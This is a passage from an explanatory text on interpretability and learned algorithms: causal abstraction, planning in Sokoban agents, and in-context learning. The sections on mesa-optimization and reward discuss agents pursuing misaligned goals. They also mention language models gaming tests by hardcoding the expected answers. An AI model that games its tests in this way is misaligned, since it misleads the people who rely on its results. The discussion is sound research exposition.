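Part of the difficulty comes from the mapping between activations and variables. Suppose the location $L$ in the adder contains two units, one holding $a$ and the other $b$, and the next layer adds all three digits at once. This network never computes $a + b$ as a separate step. Yet the hypothesis that $L$ holds $a + b$ passes every swap test, because copying both units' values from one run to another also copies their sum. The mapping itself adds $a$ and $b$, for example by converting a 4 and a 5 into a 9.

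In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove a much more general result. If the mapping can be as complicated as we like, then any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that solves it, under four further assumptions. These are that the possible inputs can be listed, that no layer loses information about the input, that every layer has activations that lead to each possible output, and that the network has enough suitably ordered parts to match the algorithm's steps.

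The adder shows roughly how this can happen. Suppose a network has memorized all thousand sums, and each input produces its own pattern of activations. A sufficiently complicated mapping can recognize the pattern for (1, 2, 3). When the test calls for replacing $a + b$ with 9, the mapping can insert another pattern that the later layers turn into 12. The network then gives the predicted output, but the mapping has computed what that output should be.

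Sutter and colleagues also trained such mappings in practice, using reversible neural networks. One task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The hypothesized algorithm works out the order in which the names appear and then picks the name that the order implies. They tested Pythia language models of four sizes, and only the two larger ones learned this task during their original training. Yet the mappings reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy at all four sizes when the models had random, untrained weights. Models with random weights can't do the task, so the method found a perfect match for an algorithm they could not have been using.

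### Limits on the mapping and stricter tests

The most common remedy is to allow only linear mappings. The method in *Finding Alignments*, called distributed alignment search, rotates a layer's axes and then swaps some of the rotated coordinates, so it can find variables spread over many units. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, the accuracy of linear mappings rose roughly as the model learned the task, while the most complex mapping was almost perfectly accurate throughout training. This suggests that linear mappings are more informative, but Sutter and colleagues say they cannot formally justify that intuition. There is also good evidence that networks represent some things nonlinearly, and a linear mapping could miss these.

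A linear mapping can also do part of the computation. In the adder with separate units for $a$ and $b$, one rotated axis is proportional to $a + b$ and another to $a - b$. Swapping only the first changes the sum and leaves the difference alone. If the sum goes from 3 to 10 and the difference stays at −1, the units hold 4.5 and 5.5. The network then outputs 13, as the hypothesis predicts, even though it has not yet added anything at the point of the swap.

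Researchers can also test whether a mapping works on inputs it was not trained on. When Sutter and colleagues trained a mapping on one set of names and tested it on another, its accuracy was low. Testing on new inputs probably rules out many mappings that work by memorization. Another useful control is running the same analysis on a network with random weights. If the method finds the algorithm there too, then finding it in the trained network does not show that training produced it.

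Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, argue that researchers should check the intermediate steps and not only the final output. Their approach needs two translations, one from activations to the explanation's symbols and one back into activations. It then requires four things to hold for almost all inputs:

- Each step of the explanation, given the network's actual previous state, predicts the network's next state.
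- The explanation still predicts each state when it runs from the beginning on its own results.
- Replacing any one step of the network with the matching step of the explanation leaves the output unchanged.
- Replacing everything up to any given step also leaves the output unchanged.

The cumulative checks matter because errors can add up. If each of three steps is wrong on 5% of inputs, the whole explanation could be wrong on as many as 15%. Palumbo and colleagues note that Nanda and colleagues' original evidence for the Clock resembled the single-step checks but did not include the cumulative ones. Palumbo and colleagues ran all four checks on that network and report that the explanation passes.

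These checks catch an explanation that gets the right answer through the wrong steps, but they don't limit how complicated the translations can be. Even the adder with separate units would pass, because the translation can turn a 4 and a 5 into a 9 and then turn the 9 back into 4.5 and 4.5, which the next layer handles as well as the original 4 and 5.

Sun and Toneva instead compare networks without naming an algorithm. They regard alignment with an algorithm as necessary but not sufficient for using it. On a name-completion task like Sutter and colleagues', their similarity score for the GPT-2 and Pythia families averaged 0.73 within one family, 0.92 within the other, and 0.13 between the two. This agrees with earlier studies that found different circuits in the two families. But the result only shows that the families probably differ, and someone still has to work out what either of them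 does. The score also depends on linear similarity between representations, so it relies on an assumption about how networks store information.

### How quickly a system learns related tasks

Evans's other test, new learning, suggests identifying a network's algorithm by how quickly the network learns related tasks, since a step already in place should be easy to reuse.

For example, suppose three linear networks all compute $a + b + c$, and we train them to double the first two digits before adding the third. The hidden units stay fixed, and gradient descent trains only the output weights, which all start at 1. The training examples are (1, 2, 3) with a target of 9 and (4, 6, 9) with a target of 29. All three networks learn both examples perfectly. We then test them on (0, 5, 0), where the correct answer is 10.

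| What the hidden units hold | Output weights after training | Answer for (0, 5, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| $a + b$, and $c$ | 2 and 1 | 10 |
| $b + c$, and $a$ | 1.4 and 2 | 7 |
| $a$, $b$ and $c$ separately | 2, 1.31 and 1.46 | 6.5 |

Only the network that had already added $a$ and $b$ learns the new task from two examples. The network with three separate units could learn it from a third suitable example, while the network that holds $b + c$ can never learn it without changing its hidden units. This test tells apart two networks that the swapping test could not distinguish. Cao and colleagues' test with a new property of an oak worked in a similar way.

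The drawback is that the result depends on the new learning rule as well as the network. Two examples don't determine three output weights, so a different optimizer could give the third network a different answer. If the hidden units could change too, the optimizer would matter for all three networks. The result also depends on which tasks count as related, and an experimenter who already suspects a particular algorithm will tend to choose tasks that suit it.

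None of these remedies identifies an algorithm without assumptions. Together, though, they can make an accidental match much less likely, particularly if a simple mapping between the algorithm and the network works on new inputs, fails on untrained networks and correctly predicts the effects of damage.

### Whether a learning rule is used on a network or by it

It is tempting to describe gradient descent as something used on a network and not by it. The argument for this is short:

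1. If a system uses a method, that method guides its behaviour from within.
2. Training software computes the weight updates outside the forward pass.
3. Therefore, the network does not use its learning rule.

The first premise is plausible but should specify a task and a time. A better version is that a system uses a method for a task if the method's steps help cause its behaviour while it performs the task. A network's learning rule affects its later behaviour, because a different rule might have produced different weights, but that past influence doesn't mean the network uses the rule when it performs a task. Similarly, a student who revised with flashcards doesn't use them during the test. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point with training wheels, which a child may need while learning to cycle but doesn't use afterwards.

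We can test this version with interventions. Changing Adam's running averages during training changes the next weight update. The network does not use Adam to add, because changing or deleting those averages while the trained network is adding leaves the sum the same.

The second premise is true of ordinary training, because nothing in the forward pass depends on the gradient being calculated. Backpropagation is not entirely "outside" the network, though, since it uses the network's own weights and activations. Some networks also have a learning rule within the forward pass, and the premise is false for that inner rule.

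The conclusion follows from the two premises only if we also assume that the network is nothing more than its forward pass. Otherwise, a process could take place outside the forward pass and still belong to the network, just as digestion belongs to a student but isn't part of the student's arithmetic.

A learning rule can operate inside a brain without the brain using it for the task at hand. Synapses change through processes inside the brain rather than through outside software, often while the person is doing something else. Suppose a drug could stop a student's synapses from changing for ten seconds without otherwise affecting her brain. She could probably still add 47 and 38. If the drug worked for a month, she would learn much less. This suggests that her brain uses plasticity to learn arithmetic, but not to work out a sum she already knows how to do. A task that depends on synapses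 changing within seconds could give a different result.

The same answer works for artificial systems once we say what the system includes. A network with fixed weights doesn't use gradient descent, but a system that also includes the training software uses it to learn, though still not to add. Neither boundary is wrong, but people who draw it in different places can appear to disagree about learning when they don't. If a model's weights change every hour in response to its users, it is often more natural to include the training software, because its updates explain much of the model's behaviour over a week.

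An AI agent could also choose to use gradient descent. Suppose a language model with access to a computer writes a training program and runs it on a copy of its own weights. The program computes the updates outside the model's forward pass, as before, but the model now decides when to train and on what data. Gradient descent is then part of the agent's strategy, just as flashcards are part of the student's. But the model's forward passes carried out a different procedure when it decided to write the program.

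## Planning learned by a rule that does no planning

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment, and training adjusts its weights based on the rewards that follow. Some agents seem to learn to plan this way, even though the learning rule itself does no planning.

### Model-free and model-based learning

Model-based methods use a model of the environment to predict what will happen after each possible action, as a chess program does when it works out the position each move would lead to. Model-free methods learn from the rewards that followed past actions, without predicting where an action leads.

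Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained agents with a version of REINFORCE, the model-free rule that Liu and colleagues tested on the choices of mice. In simplified form, it changes the weights $\theta$ after each action by

$$\Delta\theta = \eta \, (g - v) \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a)$$

Here $\pi_\theta(a)$ is the probability the network gave to the action it took, $g$ is the total reward that followed, and $v$ is the network's estimate of that total. The rule raises the probability of actions that bring more reward than estimated and lowers the probability of those that bring less.

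Suppose an agent is equally likely to push a box left or right, and its estimate of the reward to come is 3. It pushes left and then collects 5. If each direction has its own adjustable score and the learning rate is 0.1, the update raises the score for left by $0.1 \times 2 \times 0.5 = 0.1$ and lowers the score for right by the same amount, without using any prediction of where the box will end up. The probability of pushing left in this position rises from 50% to 55%. If the agent had collected only 2, the probability would have fallen to 47.5%.

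Whether a model-free agent can plan depends partly on how planning is defined. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of reinforcement learning, defines it as "producing or improving decisions by computing with a model of the environment". If engineers have to supply the model, a model-free agent by definition can't plan, but a network could also learn a model.

Guez and colleagues avoided this by testing behaviour. They expected a planning agent to handle new situations, learn from fairly little data and do better with more time to compute. Their agents did all three, but a large collection of learned rules of thumb might produce the same behaviour.

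Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, therefore looked inside one of these agents. They count an agent as planning if it forms possible sequences of future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on the result.

### Reading a plan from a Sokoban agent

The agent plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable.

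Its network is a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), a design that Guez and colleagues introduced. Each of its three layers holds 32 activations for every square of the 8-by-8 board, and updates them by applying the same small set of weights to each square and its neighbours. The network runs through its layers three times, called ticks, before every move, and the activations carry over from one tick to the next. After 250 million moves of training, the agent solved 97.3% of levels it had not seen.

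Bush and colleagues guessed that the agent stores two facts about each square: the direction from which it will next step onto the square, and the direction in which it will next push a box off it. Either can also be "never". They trained linear probes to predict these facts from the 32 activations at a single square. The probes did far better than similar probes given only the board. Adding the activations of neighbouring squares barely helped, so the network seems to store the information about each square at the matching position.

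They also tested whether the agent stores a timed list of moves, such as "left in three steps, then up". Probes given the whole grid of activations predicted this only slightly better than probes given only the board, so the plan is more like a map with arrows on it than a list of moves.

The arrows Bush and colleagues drew usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, often several at once. This resembles bidirectional search, a standard method that searches from both the start and the goal until the two searches meet. In one level, the first plan was to push a box down a corridor to a nearby target, which would have blocked the agent's way. A few ticks later, the plan had changed to a longer route that worked.

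Bush and colleagues designed the levels in these examples to make plans easy to see. The examples suggest that the agent evaluates its plans, but measurements across many ordinary levels are stronger evidence. In one such measurement, Bush and colleagues held the agent still for five moves at the start of 1,000 levels. The probes' predictions of its later behaviour became more accurate over the 15 extra ticks, which shows that the agent's plans improve with computation.

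### Changing the plan

To test whether the agent uses this map, Bush and colleagues built 200 levels with a short and a long route for the agent to walk, and 200 with a short and a long route for pushing a box. The agent normally chose the short route. They then changed its activations by adding the probe's direction for "never" along the short route and its direction for an arrow at the start of the long one. They counted an intervention as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the test with random directions of similar size.

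| Intervention | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, probe directions | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's route, random directions | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, probe directions | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random directions | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The random directions worked surprisingly often, and their success varied widely from one set to another. Part of the 56.2% for boxes at the first layer may therefore come simply from disrupting the short route. The third-layer result is much harder to explain this way. After successful interventions, the rest of the map often changed to match the new route, as expected if the agent had replanned.

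The timing of the map's appearance in training also fits with the agent using it to plan. Guez and colleagues had found that DRC agents solve about 5% more medium-difficulty levels if they have to wait before their first move. Bush and colleagues examined a copy of their agent after every million moves for the first 50 million, and found that it began to benefit reliably from waiting only once the probes could read its plans well.

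### Tracing the plan to the weights

A plan can form without a search. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, define search as generating several possible plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and choosing the best. They trained their own DRC network and found a plan that predicted box movements up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. But they found no sign that the network held competing plans at the same time or assigned each plan a value. They concluded, with low confidence, that it does not search.

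They also found that the agent sometimes walks in circles before making an irreversible push. Its plan changed 60% faster during these circles than at other times. Training can favour circling if the extra computation prevents enough mistakes, because the agent loses only 0.1 points per step and gains a bonus of 10 for solving the level.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, went further by examining the weights of the same network. The network has 96 channels, each with one activation for every square. In 59 of them, the path channels, a high activation meant that a box or the agent would later move from that square in a certain direction or in one of several directions. Erasing what the path channels carried over from earlier steps lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%,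 compared with 41.3% for 37 randomly chosen path channels.

The weights between path channels show how a route grows:

1. Weights that respond to boxes, targets and the agent start short pieces of route next to them.
2. Other weights copy activation from one square to the next. For a push to the right, this means one square to the right when extending forward from a box, and one to the left when extending backward from a target. Weaker weights let a route turn.
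3. Walls and other obstacles add negative activation, which the same copying weights carry back along the route until it disappears.
4. Where routes conflict, channels for different directions suppress each other, and the strongest one usually wins.

When the agent pushes a box right, the box moves one square to the right, so the copying weights contain part of a model of the game. Nobody supplied this model, and the learning rule doesn't contain it.

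In a level with two equally good routes, both were active at first, and then one suppressed the other. When Taufeeque and colleagues removed the weights responsible, both stayed active. The 2024 study had not found this kind of competition, so its conclusion about search now looks too negative. Taufeeque and colleagues also used their account to make the network work on a larger board. It had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, but multiplying the copying weights by 1.4 allowed it to solve a 40-by-40 level.

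They found the same copying and suppression in four more networks they trained separately. The account is still incomplete because they could not interpret 21 of the 96 channels.

### How much the architecture supplied

One might object that the DRC's designers had already done most of the work. The network repeats its computation several times per move, which is useful for planning, and it has a grid that matches the board. Guez and colleagues compared it with other architectures on the same kind of Sokoban levels:

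| Architecture | Design | Levels solved after a billion steps |
|---|---|---|
| DRC | Recurrent, with a grid | 99% |
| ResNet | Deep, with a grid but no recurrence | 96% |
| CNN | Simpler, with a grid but no recurrence | 92% |
| I2A | Simulates possible futures | 84% |
| LSTM | Recurrent, without a grid | 74% |
| ATreeC | Mirrors a tree search | 57% |
| VIN | Mirrors a standard planning algorithm | 56% |

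The three designs with a built-in planning structure did worse than the simple CNN, so that structure was not enough for good performance. Recurrence was not enough either, since the LSTM solved fewer levels than the CNN, and extra time before the first move did not help a simple version of the LSTM.

Recurrence doesn't seem to be necessary for forming plans. Bush and colleagues also trained a 24-block ResNet, which processes each position in a single pass through its layers. Using probes, they found the same two kinds of arrow inside it. The plan for the boxes became more accurate until about the tenth block, and the plan for the agent's own movements until about the sixteenth. Interventions on the first block were very successful. Plans therefore seem to develop from layer to layer, much as they develop from tick to tick in the DRC. Bush and colleagues describe this evidence as preliminary.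 In two of the four levels they illustrate, the ResNet had not formed a working plan by its tenth block.

The grid is harder to dismiss, because all the networks in which these researchers found plans have one. A push to the right has the same effect anywhere on an open board, so a network that applies the same weights to every square has to learn this only once. The LSTM has no such shortcut. The objection is therefore partly right, because the architecture supplied the map and a way to spread information between neighbouring squares, though not the arrows, which became readable only during training.

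The task matters too. The agents usually trained on 900,000 different levels, too many to memorize easily. When Guez and colleagues used only 10,000 levels, the success rate of a DRC with three layers and three ticks was 6.5 percentage points lower on new levels than on training levels. The gap was 33.5 points for a DRC with one layer and one tick.

Bush and colleagues also trained a DRC on Mini PacMan, a maze game with moving ghosts. They found little evidence of a map covering the rest of the game. Probes limited to the next 16 steps worked better, but the researchers did not report any interventions. They say it is still unknown whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

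The learning rule's role is the least clear. Guez and colleagues also trained their networks to imitate an expert player, but did not look for plans inside the networks trained this way. If imitation produced the same map, architecture and task would explain most of the result, and the model-free rule would be only one way to produce it. The existing studies do show that a network can learn to predict the consequences of its actions from a rule that does not predict them.

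### Being optimized and being an optimizer

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) distinguishes systems that have been optimized from systems that optimize. Its example of the first kind is a bottle cap, which keeps water in a bottle because a person searched for a design that would, but which doesn't search for anything itself.

"Risks from Learned Optimization" uses the word "optimizer" more broadly than for methods such as Adam. It defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score highly on an objective represented inside the system. The learning process is the base optimizer. If it produces a network that is itself an optimizer, that network is a mesa-optimizer, from a Greek word for "below". The term refers to the whole network, not to a smaller agent inside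 it.

A mesa-optimizer has its own objective, which may differ from the one used in training. Suppose we train an agent to find doors in mazes where every door is red. Looking for doors and looking for red things earn the same reward, so the agent could learn either objective. If the doors are later blue, an agent that learned to look for red things will still search skilfully, but not for doors. Hubinger and colleagues call the task of preventing such mismatches the inner alignment problem.

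There were no known examples of mesa-optimizers when the term was coined. Taufeeque and colleagues claim that the Sokoban network is one. They argue that activation in the path channels works like a score, since targets raise it, obstacles lower it, and the network usually selects the route with the strongest activation. They also argue that this score differs from the training reward, because the agent loses points for every step but longer routes do not have weaker activations.

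The agent still tends to choose shorter routes, because they join up sooner. If routes grow by one square per tick from each end, a six-square route is complete after three ticks and a ten-square route after five. By then, the shorter route may already have suppressed the longer one, although the network never computed the length of either. Taufeeque and colleagues used this account to make the agent choose the longer of two routes.

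The network clearly has competing plans and a way of selecting one, but it is less clear whether it has an objective in Hubinger and colleagues' sense. Its preference for short routes comes from how fast activation spreads, not from computing and comparing scores. Some ties are settled only because suppression is stronger for one direction than for another. "Mesa-optimizer" is a reasonable label if an objective can be spread through a network's workings in this way, but a poor one if the objective has to be stored explicitly.

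Hubinger and colleagues' definition is open to question because internal search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for their main worry, a system that competently pursues the wrong goal. They acknowledge this in a footnote. A network of many rules of thumb could also head for red objects after the doors turn blue. It is therefore more useful to know what a network's choices depend on than to know that it searches.

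### Why reward need not be the goal

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that an agent trained on reward won't necessarily want reward. Reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, and those computations may involve boxes and targets but not reward. Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers reward without completing the task to completing the task without reward.

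Suppose a bug in a copy of Sokoban gives 100 points for standing in one corner. An agent trained without the bug would have no reason to go there and would keep pushing boxes onto targets. An agent trained with the bug would probably learn to stand in the corner. But that wouldn't make it a reward optimizer, because it might keep standing there after someone fixed the bug.

One reply is that training selects for high reward, so it should produce agents that seek it. Turner answers that training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. Hubinger and colleagues make a similar comparison with evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes but did not make most of them care directly about doing so. They warn that the analogy is rough.

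A stronger objection is that reward is the optimization target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. *When is reward ever the optimization target?*, an online question about the essay, cites a reply by the writer Gwern that takes this view. Turner limits the argument to model-free methods that adjust an agent's action probabilities. The objection is most plausible for model-based agents that choose actions by predicting each action's reward, since the prediction then helps cause the choice.

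Part of the dispute is about whose target reward is. *Two notions of a goal: target states vs success metrics* distinguishes the states an agent acts to bring about from the measure that training uses to change the agent. After training ends, the agent still pursues its target states, but the measure no longer changes it. Reward can therefore be the target of the learning rule without being the target of the trained agent. The two kinds of goal are harder to separate in people, who keep learning while they act.

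The Sokoban network partly supports Turner's view. Its routes start from the boxes and targets in its input, not from reward, which the input doesn't include. The network does estimate future reward, because the learning rule requires $v$. But Taufeeque and colleagues think it probably gets this estimate by counting active squares in the path channels. If so, the estimate of reward depends on the plan, rather than the other way round.

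This is a fairly easy case, because a network that has only ever seen Sokoban boards has little opportunity to represent reward as something to pursue. A language model has usually read about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so training could strengthen reasoning about reward that is already there. Turner has since accepted that the original argument overlooked this. Language models sometimes exploit flaws in their tests, for example by writing code that contains the expected answers instead of solving the problem. A model might do this because it aims to get reward or because it aims to pass the tests, and telling the two apart requires a situation in which passing the tests no longer brings reward.

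## Networks that learn how to learn

A network can learn a procedure for learning, just as the Sokoban network learned to plan from a rule that does no planning. One case is in-context learning, in which a model improves at a task from examples in its input. Meta-learning is training that makes a system better at learning new tasks. An outer learning procedure changes the weights during training, and an inner one changes the activations when the trained network is given a new task. The two procedures can be the same method but don't have to be.

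### A gradient step inside an attention layer

Suppose a network's input consists of several examples, each with an input $x_i$ and a target $y_i$, followed by a query $q$ whose target the network has to predict. One way to do this is to fit a linear model, $y = w \cdot x$, by gradient descent on half the squared error:

$$L(w) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i (y_i - w \cdot x_i)^2$$

If $w$ starts at zero, the model predicts zero for every example, so each error is simply $y_i$ and the gradient is $-\sum_i y_i x_i$. One step with learning rate $\eta$ gives $w = \eta \sum_i y_i x_i$. The prediction for the query is then

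$$w \cdot q = \eta \sum_i y_i \, (x_i \cdot q)$$

With the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), a learning rate of 0.2 and a query of 3, this gives a prediction of $0.2 \times (2 \times 1 \times 3 + 4 \times 2 \times 3) = 6$. The prediction is twice the query, just as each output in the pairs is twice its input.

Linear attention, which is attention without the usual normalization, can compute this sum in one forward pass. At the query's position, an attention head compares the query with each example by multiplying their matching entries and adding up the products, then uses the total to weight a value from that example. If training sets the head's weights so that it compares $x_i$ with $q$ and takes $y_i$ as the value, the head outputs $\sum_i y_i (x_i \cdot q)$, and another weight can supply $\eta$. The network never has to store $w$ separately.

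This calculation can correctly be called either gradient descent or Hebbian learning, because the term $\eta \, y_i x_i$ is also the update in the supervised version of Hebb's rule that Baldi and Sadowski consider. The two rules agree here only because the model starts from zero, where the error equals the target. After one step, $w$ is 2 and both errors are zero, so gradient descent stops. At the next step, the Hebbian rule adds another 2 to $w$, and the prediction for the query rises to 12.

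### What trained transformers do

This construction shows that a transformer could learn from examples by gradient descent, not that any transformer does. In 2023, two groups tested whether trained transformers do so, using small ones trained on many different linear regression problems. *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (Akyürek et al.) found that the predictions closely matched those of gradient descent, ridge regression (a version of least squares that favours small weights) or exact least squares, depending on the network's depth and the noise in the data. *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (von Oswald et al.) found that a trained layer of linear attention closely matched the single gradient step. *Context Collapse* (Ott, 2025), a master's thesis that reviews this research, reports that von Oswald and colleagues also found that transformers can learn to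 improve on plain gradient descent by correcting for the curvature of the objective.

As with addition, different procedures can give the same answer. The table shows what four of them predict for a query of 3 as more examples arrive.

| Procedure | After (1, 2) | After (2, 4) | After (−1, −2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One gradient step from zero, rate 0.2 | 1.2 | 6 | 7.2 |
| Newton's method | 6 | 6 | 6 |
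| Bayesian inference between "double" and "add 1" | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Copying the target of the nearest example | 2 | 4 | 4 |

Newton's method is second-order, meaning that it uses the objective's curvature as well as its slope. With one weight, it divides the gradient by $\sum_i x_i^2$ and reaches the best fit in one step. For the first two examples, that sum is 5, so the method takes the same step as gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.2. Fu and colleagues (2023) found in *Transformers Learn Higher-Order Optimization Methods for In-Context Learning* that successive layers of a transformer matched successive stages of an iterative Newton's method better than they matched steps of gradient descent.

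Gradient descent may also be too simple a description even when it is roughly right. Ott describes a result by Ahn and colleagues that the best single layer of linear attention performs a preconditioned gradient step, meaning that it multiplies the gradient by a learned matrix. This matrix reflects the kinds of inputs used in training and can make the step larger in some directions than in others. Ott then analyses a two-layer linear transformer with the same weights in both layers and two-dimensional inputs. The best matrix only rescales the gradient when there are fewer than 15 examples, but also rotates it when there are 15 or more. A programmer would be unlikely to choose such a rule, although it belongs to a familiar family of methods.

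Most transformers use softmax attention, which passes the comparisons through an exponential and rescales them to add up to 1. Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh (2025), in *Softmax > Linear*, studied what this changes when the targets are classes. For inputs of length 1, they show that the layer can give each class the score

$$c \sum_{i \in \text{class}} \frac{e^{\beta \, x_i \cdot q}}{\sum_j e^{\beta \, x_j \cdot q}}$$

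where training sets $c$ and $\beta$. They interpret this as a step of kernel gradient descent, which fits a curved function instead of a linear one. The denominator acts like a learning rate that shrinks when many examples lie near the query.

Suppose class A has examples at angles of 10° and 80° from the query, and class B has examples at 40° and 45°. Linear attention adds up the cosines, giving 1.16 for A and 1.47 for B, so it predicts B. With $\beta = 10$, softmax attention gives A 85% of the total weight, because A has the closest example. Dragutinović and colleagues trained single layers of both kinds to classify points by the nearest of several hidden directions. Both kinds used the predicted solutions, but softmax attention did better on the harder versions of the task, and it needed both the exponential and the changing learning rate to do so. The softmax formula is also a standard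 way to average the labels of nearby examples, so "kernel gradient descent" is again one of several accurate names for it.

The Bayesian account holds that the network works out which of the tasks it has already learned to expect is producing the examples, or averages over those that fit. After (1, 2) alone, doubling and adding 1 both fit, so the table's Bayesian learner averages their answers, 6 and 4. The pair (2, 4) then rules out adding 1.

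An experiment by Shi, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers as Cross-Task Learners*, shows how much prior knowledge can matter. They trained one transformer on the full range of quadratic functions of five variables, which have 21 coefficients. They trained another on a narrow family of these functions, all mixtures of the same two functions, without telling it which two. On tasks from the narrow family, the second transformer had an average squared error of 0.078 after four examples, compared with 0.667 for the first transformer and 0.677 for ridge regression. Ridge regression needed 20 examples to reach comparable accuracy.

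Shi and colleagues conclude that a transformer learns the structure of a family of tasks during training and mainly uses its input to locate the new task within that family. But the experiment doesn't rule out gradient descent. A preconditioned gradient step could confine the search to mixtures of the two functions, and the prior knowledge would then be stored in the learned matrix. The result is mainly evidence against the idea that a transformer learns each new task without prior knowledge.

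All these networks trained on the kind of problem that researchers then tested them on. A language model trains on ordinary text, not on lists of regression examples. Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, objected that the hand-built weights in the constructions don't resemble those of real language models. They also compared in-context learning with gradient descent on the same examples in LLaMA-7B. The two methods differed in how much the order of the examples mattered and in how they changed the model's predictions. The case that in-context learning works by gradient descent is therefore fairly good for small transformers trained on regression but much weaker for language models.

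### Recognizing a source or estimating it

Even small transformers can differ in how they learn from their input. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained two-layer transformers to predict the next item in sequences from Markov chains, random processes in which the next state depends only on the current one. Each chain had ten states, and the researchers varied the number of chains used in training.

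Suppose a sequence runs A B A B A C A B A. A network could predict the next state in four ways:

| | Using how often each state occurs | Using which state follows which |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate probabilities from the sequence | A is most likely, with 5 of 9 occurrences | B is most likely, since it followed A 3 times out of 4 |
| Recognize the training chain and recall its probabilities | Match the chain by its overall frequencies | Match the chain by its transitions |

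Estimation works on any chain but needs a long enough sequence. Recognition needs less of the sequence but fails on chains the network has not seen in training.

All the networks began by estimating overall frequencies. Those trained on few chains then moved to recognition. Those trained on many chains switched abruptly to estimating transitions, which also let them handle new chains. Networks trained on an intermediate number learned to estimate transitions but later moved to recognition if training continued. The more chains there were, the longer these networks kept estimating transitions, and Gibson and colleagues infer that above a certain number of chains, networks never move to recognition.

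They suggest different causes for the two boundaries. At the lower one, the circuits for estimation and recognition compete, and the outcome depends on which forms first. At the upper one, the network has too many chains to store.

To find the circuits, the researchers replaced the information passing along each connection with its average and measured how much the predictions changed. In the circuit that estimates transitions, the first attention layer looks up the state before each position. The second finds earlier occurrences of the current state and retrieves the states that followed them. In the circuit that recognizes chains by their transitions, the second attention layer instead pools information from the whole sequence into a summary of the chain, which a later layer uses to recall what usually follows the current state.

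The estimating circuit also fits the formula for a gradient step. Let $x_i$ be a state, $y_i$ the state after it and $q$ the current state, where each state has its own input unit. Then $x_i \cdot q$ is 1 when the two states are the same and 0 otherwise, so the sum counts how often each state has followed the current one. For the sequence above, B gets a score of 3 and C a score of 1. This is correctly called gradient descent, but "counting" is a more informative description.

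### Why every context looks like a weight change

A more general result seems to support the idea that transformers train themselves as they read. In a transformer, the output of each attention layer feeds into an ordinary network layer with weights $W$. Let $f$ be the input to that layer when the transformer sees only the query, and $g$ the input when it also sees the examples. The examples then have exactly the same effect on the layer as changing its weights by

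$$\Delta W = \frac{W(g - f)\, f^\top}{\lVert f \rVert^2}$$

and leaving the examples out. This holds because $f^\top f = \lVert f \rVert^2$, so $(W + \Delta W) f = Wf + W(g - f) = Wg$. The change has rank one, meaning that it affects the layer's response along only one direction of its input.

*A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) extends this result, which Dherin and colleagues proved earlier in 2025 for a simpler case. The extended version covers every position and every block of a standard transformer, but it also has to change some of the layer's constant terms. The formula matched the real outputs of a five-layer transformer trained on regression problems almost perfectly.

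The match had to be close, because the formula is an algebraic identity. It holds for any $g$ and any nonzero $f$, even in a transformer with random weights or one given examples that make its answers worse. The weight change also depends on the query. Suppose $W = (2, 3)$, $f = (1, 0)$ and $g = (1, 1)$. The layer's output is 2 without the examples and 5 with them, so $\Delta W = (3, 0)$. For another query, with $f = (0, 1)$, this weight change has no effect.

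On its own, the rewriting gives a rule that fits the network's behaviour but does not guide it. Learning from examples should carry over to new queries. The rewriting would therefore be better evidence of learning if the weight change from one query also improved the answers to others, or if it pointed in the direction that lowers the error on the examples. Innocenti and Achour suggest studying these implicit changes in language models, where such tests would be informative.

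### Reinforcement learning without weight changes

The inner procedure can also learn from rewards. Suppose an agent plays two slot machines whose unknown odds change at the start of every game. If its input includes its past choices and winnings, training can produce fixed weights that make it try both machines and then stay with the better one. Its play improves during each game because its activations record what has happened so far.

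Jane Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, used a model-free rule to train recurrent networks on families of tasks like this. On a task designed to distinguish model-free from model-based learning, the trained networks made choices typical of model-based learning. The learned procedure was therefore a different kind of learning from the rule that produced it. Wang and colleagues proposed that, similarly, dopamine slowly adjusts connections in the brain's prefrontal cortex, and that activity there then carries out a faster kind of learning.

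A later theoretical study examined one case more exactly. In Wang, Chandra and Zhang (2025), in *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, the task is to predict the total future reward from a given state, with later rewards counting for less. Temporal-difference learning, a relative of Q-learning, does this by moving each estimate towards the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next state. In an earlier study, Jiuqi Wang and colleagues had found that a transformer trained on many such problems ended up with weights that make each layer perform one round of the method:

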